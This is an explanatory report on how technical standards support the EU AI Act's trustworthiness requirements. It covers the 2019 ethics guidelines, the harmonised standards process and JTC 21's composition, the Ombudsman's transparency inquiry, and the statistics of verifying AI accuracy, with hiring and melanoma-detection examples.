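# What Technical Standards Can and Cannot Verify About Trustworthy AI

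## Lawful, ethical and robust AI, and what a standard is

Trustworthy AI is the European Union's policy term for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. It comes from ethics guidelines that a group of experts wrote in 2019 for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. The Act's requirements are broad. An AI system for hiring, for example, must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and people must be able to oversee it. Lawmakers left most of the detail to technical standards, documents in which companies, researchers and other interested parties agree on terms, tests and procedures. According to the white paper *Standards for trustworthy AI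 in the European Union* (2026), the aim is requirements, test methods and documentation that others can audit and reproduce. Some parts of trustworthiness are easier to turn into such requirements and tests than others.

### The three components

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its 52 members included academics, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. Smuha, who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Many governments and organisations had already issued lists of AI principles, and she describes the group's job as turning principles into steps that developers could take, so that voluntary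 ethics commitments would do more than generate good publicity.

A lawful system is one whose makers and users comply with all applicable laws, such as data protection, equality and product safety law. The Guidelines offer little help with this because the group treated legal compliance as a prerequisite and advised on what goes beyond it. The December draft had only two components, one covering respect for rights, regulation and ethical principles and the other covering technical robustness. Commenters objected that the first component mixed law and ethics, which confused readers and at worst looked like "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. After a small legal task force reviewed the text, the group split that component into a lawful one and an ethical one. Fundamental rights such as equality and privacy belong to both, because they are moral entitlements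 of every human being and also enforceable in court.

The group included an ethical component because laws can lag behind technology, fall out of step with ethical norms, or be poorly suited to a problem. It named four principles that AI should follow: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result).

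The group included robustness because good intentions do not prevent accidents. Technical robustness means that the software works reliably and withstands errors and attacks, and social robustness means that it does no unintended harm to the people and institutions around it. The social sense also helped the group answer critics of the draft who held that trust exists only between persons, so that nobody can properly trust a machine. Smuha notes that the group replied in the final text that trustworthiness concerns the whole setting, including the people who develop, deploy and use the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* nevertheless finds that the Guidelines assume AI systems can themselves be objects of trust, and calls this assumption non-trivial.

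In the group's scheme, each component is necessary but none is sufficient. Suppose an employer receives two thousand applications for twenty posts and uses a CV-screening tool to score them, so that recruiters need read only the top hundred. The provider, meaning the company that developed and sells the tool, has respected data protection law, told applicants about the software, and kept sex, age and ethnic origin out of the scoring. The tool may still be useless. For example, it might score a CV 80 when the text is in one column and 45 when the same text is in two, so that the shortlist depends on layout. A law that demands only good data handling can therefore leave an employer with a lawful tool that does not work. The components do overlap, however, because poor accuracy can itself be a legal failing once the AI Act's requirements for such tools apply.

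Suppose the provider fixes the layout problem. The same CV now always gets the same score, and the scores closely match the decisions that the firm's recruiters made over the past ten years. But those recruiters marked down people who had taken time out to care for a child or a sick parent, and the model does the same. The tool is reliable but unjust, and whether it is also unlawful depends on who is disadvantaged and whether the employer can justify it. A well-meant practice can also be unlawful. For example, a provider that collects applicants' ethnic origin to look for bias may breach data protection law. And a tool that does well in the laboratory can go wrong in the office if recruiters stop reading the CVs with middling scores or applicants learn which keywords raise their scores.

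### The seven requirements

From the four principles the group derived seven more concrete requirements. In shortened form, following the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, they are:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody supervises the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
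3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, looks after the quality and integrity of its data, and controls access to them.
4. Transparency: people can trace what the system did, get an explanation suited to them, and know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, people with disabilities can use it, and those whom it affects have a say throughout its life.
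6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations included, and is environmentally sustainable.
7. Accountability: somebody answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

These can conflict. The provider that wants to test its CV tool for bias needs data that it would have to avoid using to protect privacy. Commenters on the draft asked what to do in such cases, and the group added a section on trade-offs. The group also said that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off, and advised that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development and use should not go ahead in that form.

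The third chapter of the Guidelines turned each requirement into a list of questions. Organisations tested the list in the second half of 2019, and the group published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. Developers and organisations that use AI systems can voluntarily use it to assess their own systems. An outside assessor who has to compare two systems, or reject one, needs firmer criteria. In a second report, published in June 2019, the group also urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives.

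### What a technical standard is

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated or continuous use and that nobody is obliged to follow. A technical specification is a document that sets requirements for a product, process, service or system. These requirements may concern quality, performance or safety, as well as terminology, test methods, packaging or labels. The recognised international bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards together. The European bodies include CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the standards for the AI Act. A European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law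 can carry legal weight, although compliance remains voluntary.

Some standards are very detailed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an essay from a British research institute, cites the US federal standard for children's car seats, which is legally binding there. The standard is more than 18,000 words long and even requires testers to wash the crash-test dummies' clothes at between 71 and 82 °C. This detail is meant to ensure that two laboratories testing the same seat get the same result. Other standards may only give a word an agreed meaning.

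The type of standard affects what a company can prove by following it. Terminology standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989 describes the stages of an AI system's life cycle, and a draft ISO/IEC specification on checking AI systems refers to those stages. Measurement standards describe how to assess something. ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, covers the use of formal methods, which are techniques of mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. Process standards concern how an organisation works. A company can fully follow a risk management standard and still build a poor product, though it should at least know where the product is weak. Performance standards set the level that the product itself must reach. A car seat that protects the dummy too little in the test crash fails, however well the manufacturer runs its factory. One document can belong to several of these types,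 as the car-seat standard does by describing the test and setting the limits.

For AI, standards bodies produced the other kinds first. In April 2024, Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed eight published ISO/IEC documents on the subject. They included an overview of trustworthiness, a report on bias, guidance on risk management and a model of software quality. Judging by the titles, none set a level of performance that an AI system must reach.

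Standards writers can specify one measure of bias in a dataset and a threshold the data must meet, or they can list several possible measures and let the company choose. The Ada Lovelace Institute found a European project of the second kind, which was to describe the characteristics of trustworthy AI with "example metrics" only. The Commission has asked for more than that in the standards for the AI Act. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the Act, they should contain concrete, verifiable specifications and testing procedures. Where they cannot cover every purpose, they should at least give a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

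### Verification, validation and a test for requirements

Engineers distinguish verification, which confirms by objective evidence that a system meets a stated requirement, from validation, which confirms by objective evidence that it suits its intended use. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition of validation for AI from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the basic vocabulary of quality management. That definition requires the evidence to relate to "a specific intended use or application". ISO replaced the 2015 edition with *Quality management* (2026) in May 2026.

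Verification and validation can produce opposite results. Suppose the contract for the CV tool requires it to agree with the firm's recruiters on at least 90 of 100 test applications. A tester counts 93 agreements, so the tool passes verification. But the employer wanted to find people who would do the job well. If its recruiters were poor judges of that, the tool reproduces their poor judgement and fails validation. Further testing against the requirement won't reveal the fault, because the fault is in the requirement itself.

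To verify a requirement, an assessor needs a defined property, a repeatable way to measure it, and an acceptance threshold, which is the value the measurement must reach. If the property is undefined, two assessors may measure different things under the same name. If the method is not repeatable, a pass may depend more on the laboratory than on the product. Without a threshold, the assessor cannot tell whether a measurement is a pass or a fail.

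The fire-resistance rating of a door has all of this. The property is how long the door holds back flames and heat. To measure it, a laboratory mounts the door in a furnace and raises the temperature along a prescribed curve that any other laboratory can repeat. Building rules then set how long a door in a given position must last. Different people therefore set the method and the threshold. Engineers can agree on the furnace test, but the required time depends on the building and on how much risk the public authorities will accept. Even here, a pass leaves validation open, because a fire in an office differs from the furnace test and a door with an excellent rating will not hold back fire if somebody has wedged it open.

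"Treat applicants fairly" does not define a property, a method or a threshold, so somebody has to choose them. Fairness might mean that the tool shortlists the same share of women as of men, that equally good candidates have equal chances, or that sex plays no part in the score. If the provider chooses equal shares, it must then decide which groups to compare, over which vacancies, and how many applicants make a sufficient sample. For a threshold, it could borrow the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in employment that the Ada Lovelace Institute mentions as a precedent. Under that rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the most successful group's rate. If the tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.7, and the tool fails. If it shortlisted 24 women, the ratio would be 0.8 and the tool would pass.

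An assessor can now verify a ratio. But a tool that drew names at random would usually select men and women at similar rates and so pass too, and people disagree about whether such a ratio captures fairness at all. Terms that sound technical raise the same difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether the "representativeness" of a dataset is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, which draws on interviews with members of JTC 21, Gornet (2025) concludes that even definitions of seemingly technical terms carry values. She also finds that standards bodies tend to avoid the hard choices by writing in general terms, so their documents repeat the ethics charters instead of making them concrete.

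A requirement's importance does not depend on whether an assessor can verify it. For example, a rule might require an employer to keep a record of every automatic rejection of a job applicant for two years. The property is clear, an auditor can check it by sampling rejections and looking for their records, and the threshold is that none may be missing. The auditor can finish this check in an afternoon without learning whether any of those applicants deserved to be rejected.

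## How a standard becomes evidence of legal compliance

Harmonised standards are technical standards written at the European Commission's request to support a law. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has approved and listed in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, the authorities must presume that its AI system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and it applies only after the standard is listed.

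Since 1985, EU lawmakers have set broad "essential requirements" for products such as toys and machinery and left standards bodies to work out the technical detail. These laws dealt mainly with safety, later also with health and occasionally with the environment. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the AI Act is the first to use this method to protect fundamental rights as well. It does so for high-risk AI systems, which include tools for screening CVs.

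### From a legal requirement to the Official Journal

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy. It gives no figure, because a level that is good enough for sorting job applications may be far too low for detecting tumours. A provider therefore cannot learn from the Act alone which tests to run or what results to aim for.

To fill such gaps, the Commission sends the standards bodies a standardisation request. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matches the final text. The Commission lists ten areas in its FAQ on the standards, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A request names the subjects and legal provisions to cover, but the people who write the standards choose the tests. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress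 every six months and say how they have involved small companies and groups such as consumers and workers.

JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards body, and their employer usually pays the membership fee. Some work for companies, research institutes or public bodies, and others are self-employed. European Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write the text and cannot vote. Seven officials were observers in February 2026, when the Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Five of them came from the unit that supervises how the Act works in practice.

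When the committee has finished a draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anybody can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. If they approve the text, it becomes a European standard, and the prefix of its number changes from prEN, which marks drafts, to EN. The vote does not settle whether the standard is good enough for the law, and a provider that follows it does not yet gain a presumption of conformity.

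The Commission decides that question in a separate review. Its officials use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC, which was originally meant for the outside consultants who used to review harmonised standards. A standard must be consistent with the law and should not reinterpret it. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that a company can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Together, these criteria largely amount to requiring a property, a method and a threshold, although the items the Commission described to the Ombudsman do not expressly include a threshold.

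The Commission tried out the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025, with about a dozen officials. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that companies already use for managing AI within their organisations, could serve for the Act's article on quality management. It rejected the standard for this purpose, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act.

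If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. An EU member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Gornet and Maxwell regard this as weak democratic control, since neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard.

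### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40 of the Act, which the European Commission restates in its 2025 request, a system that conforms to all or part of a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements only where the standard, or that part of it, covers them. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which provisions of the Act.

EN 18286, the first AI standard to reach the Official Journal, covers the provider's quality management system. A company that sells a CV-screening tool and follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to meet the legal requirements for how it organises its work. This presumption does not cover the accuracy of the scores, the tests for bias or the recruiters' ability to overrule the tool. The company must produce other evidence for each of these, even if its quality management is certified.

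Authorities can also rebut the presumption. Suppose a cited accuracy standard existed and the CV tool had passed every test in it. A national authority might then test the tool on nurses' applications and find that it misreads foreign qualifications and rejects most of the people who hold them. The authority could order the provider to correct the fault even though the tool had passed the standard's tests, but it would have to prove that the tool does not comply. If a provider has not followed a cited standard, the provider has to prove that its tool complies.

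Providers are not legally required to follow harmonised standards. They can use another standard or their own tests and explain why these satisfy the AI Act. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this freedom is worth much. They cite an Advocate General, a legal adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought that no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of having to prove compliance alone. This argument assumes that harmonised standards exist, but most of the Act's requirements have none yet, so providers preparing for it now have to work out their own evidence.

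### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the legal requirements. Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment, based mainly on what the system is for.

In most of the sensitive areas the Act lists, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, providers assess their own compliance. The maker of the CV tool checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It may do this even if it has not followed harmonised standards, and no outside assessor has to see the result before the tool goes on sale.

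The rule for biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, is stricter. A provider may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body, an outside organisation designated by an EU country for this work, must assess the system. With only a quality management standard in the Official Journal, no provider of a biometric system could yet choose self-assessment.

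AI in a product that already falls under EU safety law, such as a medical device, generally goes through the assessment procedure for that product. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer can use that option for a product with high-risk AI only if it also follows harmonised standards for the AI Act's requirements.

Gornet and Maxwell criticise both self-assessment and assessment by notified bodies. They question whether a company should judge the risk that its own product poses to people's rights without outside review. Notified bodies are independent, but their accreditation is meant to show that they are impartial and technically competent, and is little evidence that they understand fundamental rights. Their independence may make their assessments more credible, but not necessarily better informed on every requirement.

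Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. It can then sell the system anywhere in the EU without first getting approval from a public authority. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, treats the mark as an important sign of compliance but not as proof.

Consumers often think the CE mark means more than it does. Gornet and Maxwell cite research in which people had trouble saying what the mark stands for, and they point to breast implants and glucose monitors that carried it and were seriously defective. On a CV-screening tool, the mark would record the provider's own declaration that the tool meets the AI Act. An employer who wants to know how often the tool overlooks good candidates would still have to ask for the test results.

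### One standard in the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. For a provider's legal position, the standard changes only how to show compliance with the article on quality management, although CEN-CENELEC had written in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything".

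The checklist used in the review favors requirements on the product over requirements on the company, but the review's first result, EN 18286, sets requirements on the company. It does so because Article 17 obliges every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system.

The other standards are still drafts. In July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the Act the committee has covered. JTC 21 planned a broad standard on trustworthiness but later split it. By July it had separate drafts for logging, transparency and human oversight. The parts on accuracy and robustness, the two requirements that sound most like ordinary engineering, are among the furthest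 behind, since JTC 21 did not register them as separate projects until August.

The table lists the ten areas of the Commission's request with the relevant articles and drafts. Except for EN 18286, it matches drafts to articles by subject, because the official annexes linking clauses to legal provisions become available only once a standard is cited.

| Area | Article of the AI Act | Standard or draft | Stage |
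|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | In development, July 2026 |
| Record keeping (logging) | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development, July 2026 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
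| Accuracy | 15 | Separate project; also prEN 18281 on computer vision | Project registered August 2026; prEN 18281 in development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | Separate project | Registered August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

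The delay has already led the EU to postpone most duties for high-risk systems. In July 2026, it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. This moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says compliance had proved more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements.

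It is unclear whether the extra time is enough. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by the end of August 2027 for providers of hiring tools to have them when their obligations begin. Providers would need them earlier than that, since one that learns in November which tests to run can't redesign its product by December. The Commission may also take longer to review a standard on accuracy than one on quality management.

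### Who decides what a standard contains

Private bodies write harmonised standards, but in practice these standards can determine what a company must do to comply with the law. In 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over stone sold to an Irish builder, that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. The court relied on the Commission's control over the process, since the Commission requests the standards, monitors the drafting and decides on publication.

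If standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them. But CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in theirs, and national bodies normally sell copies. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and won in the EU's General Court in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that judgment and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, reasoning that people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. Gornet and Maxwell note that the ruling seems to leave the copyright untouched. They also found it unclear whether the EU must now publish every harmonised standard or only provide copies on request.

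Both cases concerned finished standards, but the important choices come earlier, when a committee decides which properties to measure, how to measure them and what to leave to the company. Gornet and Maxwell argue that these choices are hard to separate from value judgements. A committee that chooses a formula for fairness, for example, can settle a question that lawmakers and judges would normally decide, so its membership matters.

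Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, identified 143 members of JTC 21, according to Euronews (2025). Companies had 54 representatives and consultancies had 24, which together made up 55% of the members identified. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society accounted for 9%.

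The Commission cited a different result to the Ombudsman. In a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 65 of the 143 members as coming from neither companies nor consultancies, but that group would also have been a majority if just seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot easily check which result is right, because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform and the membership list there does not show who employs each expert.

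A headcount is a rough measure of influence, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a draft can do more than a volunteer who comes to one meeting a month. However, Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this participation. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standardisation work, of which AI is only a part.

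These organisations have less access to the development of international standards, which CEN and CENELEC can adopt as European ones. Gornet and Maxwell report that about a third of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from the IEC. European consumer and worker groups have no official right to take part in ISO's or the IEC's work. When JTC 21 adopts an international text, the European standard may therefore include choices that these groups had little chance to influence.

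The Commission defends industry's strong role in writing standards, arguing that the work requires detailed technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the results. Gornet and Maxwell see a conflict of interest, because companies help write the rules that will apply to them. Both points seem right. A committee without AI developers might specify tests that nobody can run, but developers have reason to prefer tests that their products already pass.

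### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted to know how the committee makes decisions. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and a code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), one of the main public sources on JTC 21, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details.

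In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. It complained to the Ombudsman in July. The Commission replied in August that the responsible department did not hold these documents. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, with public membership, declarations of interest and published minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

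One issue was how much responsibility the Commission bears for the content of standards. The European Commission (2025) had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January that it was not responsible for the technical content and could only endorse or refuse the finished text. The European Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with the "detailed monitoring" described in the *James Elliott* judgment. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that it may not interfere with the technical substance as long as the standard complies with the law.

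This gives the committee considerable discretion. If two accuracy tests would both satisfy Article 15, its experts choose between them, and the Commission says it has no power to impose the one they reject.

The Commission also rejected the call for more disclosure. It argued that a standard has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 judgment on public access does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It considered the rules for expert groups unsuitable too, because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a good objection to adopting all of those rules but a weaker one to publishing affiliations, since an expert from an AI company could stay on the committee with their employer listed publicly.

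In an answer that the Commission attached to its own, CEN-CENELEC said that all interested parties can comment during the public enquiry. It also said it had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can use these to learn which standards are in preparation, and they can eventually comment on a draft. Without the minutes, though, they cannot easily find out which alternatives the experts rejected or why.

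Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally demand more openness from the standards bodies.

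She closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, was meaningfully reviewing the substance of standards, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press for more transparency and made several suggestions. The press release, published two days later, was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

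The decision clears only the Commission, because the Ombudsman could not judge CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Her finding about the review rests on limited evidence, since only one AI Act standard had completed it by then and harder cases, such as bias and human oversight, were still to come.

### When the Commission writes the rules itself

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements it sets itself, if harmonised standards from JTC 21 are missing or inadequate. It may do so, for example, if the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Providers that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a cited standard.

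Common specifications would leave the choices to the Commission, a public institution that answers to Parliament and the courts. The Commission would still face the same difficult choices, such as how to measure bias in a hiring tool, and it would lose some of the practical knowledge that company experts bring to a committee.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays but was not planning common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. Guidance can help a provider prepare, but following it does not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

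The general rules may change too. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-source organisation OpenForum Europe, discusses common specifications and new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, among other subjects. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and JTC 21 will probably have to finish much of its work under the existing rules.

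## Accuracy: what a statistical test can prove

Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy of high-risk systems. In data science, accuracy has a narrow meaning, the share of a system's answers that are correct. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for a system's ability to do the job its developers designed it for. Under either meaning, an assessor can check only a specific claim, such as "this system gets fewer than one case in 1,000 wrong". To verify that claim, a tester has to define the cases, decide what counts as an error, set a limit, draw test cases at random, and work out how much of the result could be due to chance.

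### Defining the cases and drawing them

A system's application distribution is the population of cases it will be used on. For example, software that flags possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles may make few errors on close-ups from a clinic's camera but many on phone pictures taken in a badly lit bathroom. Its error rate is an average over a set of pictures, so the rate depends on the mix of pictures in that set.

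Nobody can write down the probability of every photograph a user might take, so *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) proposes describing how to collect one random case at a time. For the mole checker, the description might require the tester to pick a general practice in the EU at random, pick one of the adults who came in about a mole that month, and photograph the mole from 10 cm with a specified camera. The description is good enough if people who know the field, but had no part in the development, all understand it the same way. Nessler and colleagues think the AI Act's term "intended purpose" is too loose for this. A purpose such as "detecting melanoma" does not specify whose moles to photograph.

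After the developers have finished training the model, the tester draws cases from this distribution at random and independently of one another. If 300 patients supply ten photographs each, the tester does not have 3,000 independent cases, because one patient with unusual skin may cause ten errors at once. Overlap with the training data can also spoil a test. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) gives the example of a model that tells native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person are in both the training and the test data, the model can score well by recognising that person's voice, which won't help it classify new speakers.

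The tester also needs to know the correct answer for each case. A laboratory can examine a mole that a doctor has removed. But doctors rarely remove moles that look harmless, so the tester may have to follow the patients who still have them for years. The problem is worse for a CV-screening tool, because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### What a faultless test proves

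Suppose the software is wrong in a fraction p of the cases in its application distribution. The chance that it gets one random case right is 1 − p. Because the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p)^n.

The tester wants to rule out an error rate of 0.1% or more. If the error rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of a faultless test is 0.999^n, and if the error rate is higher, the chance is smaller still. A tester who will accept at most a 5% risk of a lucky pass therefore needs an n for which

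0.999^n ≤ 0.05, that is, n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

If the software gets all 2,995 test cases right, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. This means that software with an error rate of 0.1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this software's error rate is below 0.1%.

As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free cases needed to rule out a given error rate is three divided by that rate. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 cases, 0.01% takes about 30,000, and one in a million takes about three million. A company that reports 1,000 cases without an error has shown only that its system's error rate is below about 0.3%.

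Software that meets the limit can also fail the test. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error. Even at 0.01%, it would fail about one time in four. A larger test reduces this problem. With about 4,740 cases, for example, the software can make one error and the tester can still claim the same confidence. The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance, because otherwise a company could keep adding cases until its software passed.

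### Which errors to count

Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose that 10,000 people have a mole checked and 100 of them have melanoma. Software that labels every mole "healthy" is right 9,900 times, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses every cancer. A real detector might find 90 of the 100 melanomas and raise a false alarm for 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Its accuracy is lower, about 95%, but only the detector is useful, because it finds most of the melanomas.

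| Metric | What it measures | Always "healthy" | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | 99% | 95% |
| Recall | Share of melanomas that the software finds | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people whom it clears | 100% | 95% |
| Precision | Share of its alarms that are correct | No alarms | 15% |

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) cites a skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. If one person in 500 had melanoma, software that labelled everyone healthy would also be 99.8% accurate. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised the draft AI Act in 2022 for relying on accuracy metrics, because a system with a high score can still miss enough cancers to cause deaths. The Commission's broader definition of accuracy addresses that objection but does not specify which metric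 a provider should use.

A provider can combine several metrics into one number. The F-score, for example, combines precision and recall, and can give more weight to either. A single number makes it easy to set a limit, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that it makes it harder for outsiders to see which errors the provider considered worse. They also discuss multiplying one kind of error by a factor, so that a missed melanoma might count as much as 50 false alarms. This makes the judgement explicit, but some philosophers deny that anyone can weigh a death against a busy clinic's time on one scale. If the provider reports recall and precision separately, someone still has to make the same judgement when setting a minimum for each.

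The metric also affects the size of the test. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of melanomas, a tester must see it catch 299 melanomas without a miss. If 1% of people have a melanoma, finding that many means examining about 30,000 people chosen at random. Collecting melanomas and harmless moles separately is cheaper, and Nessler and colleagues accept such shortcuts if the tester corrects for them mathematically. The correction is needed because 95% of the detector's alarms would be correct in a test set that is half melanomas, compared with 15% among the 10,000 people above.

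### Whether anyone can set a minimum for AI

Nessler and colleagues want the minimum to be based on a risk analysis. Suppose that 100,000 people a year will use the mole checker, that 1,000 of them have melanoma, and that the health authority will tolerate 20 missed cases. The software may then miss at most 2% of melanomas, and a test in which it misses none would need to include 149 melanomas to show that it meets this limit. That number can be calculated from the 20 tolerated misses, but the 20 is a judgment the health authority has to make.

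Gornet and Maxwell note that product standards often set limits, for example on the error rate of a safety component in a machine. For AI, they consider such standards "nearly impossible to establish today" because AI systems are probabilistic, so the outcome of a test depends heavily on the situation and the training data.

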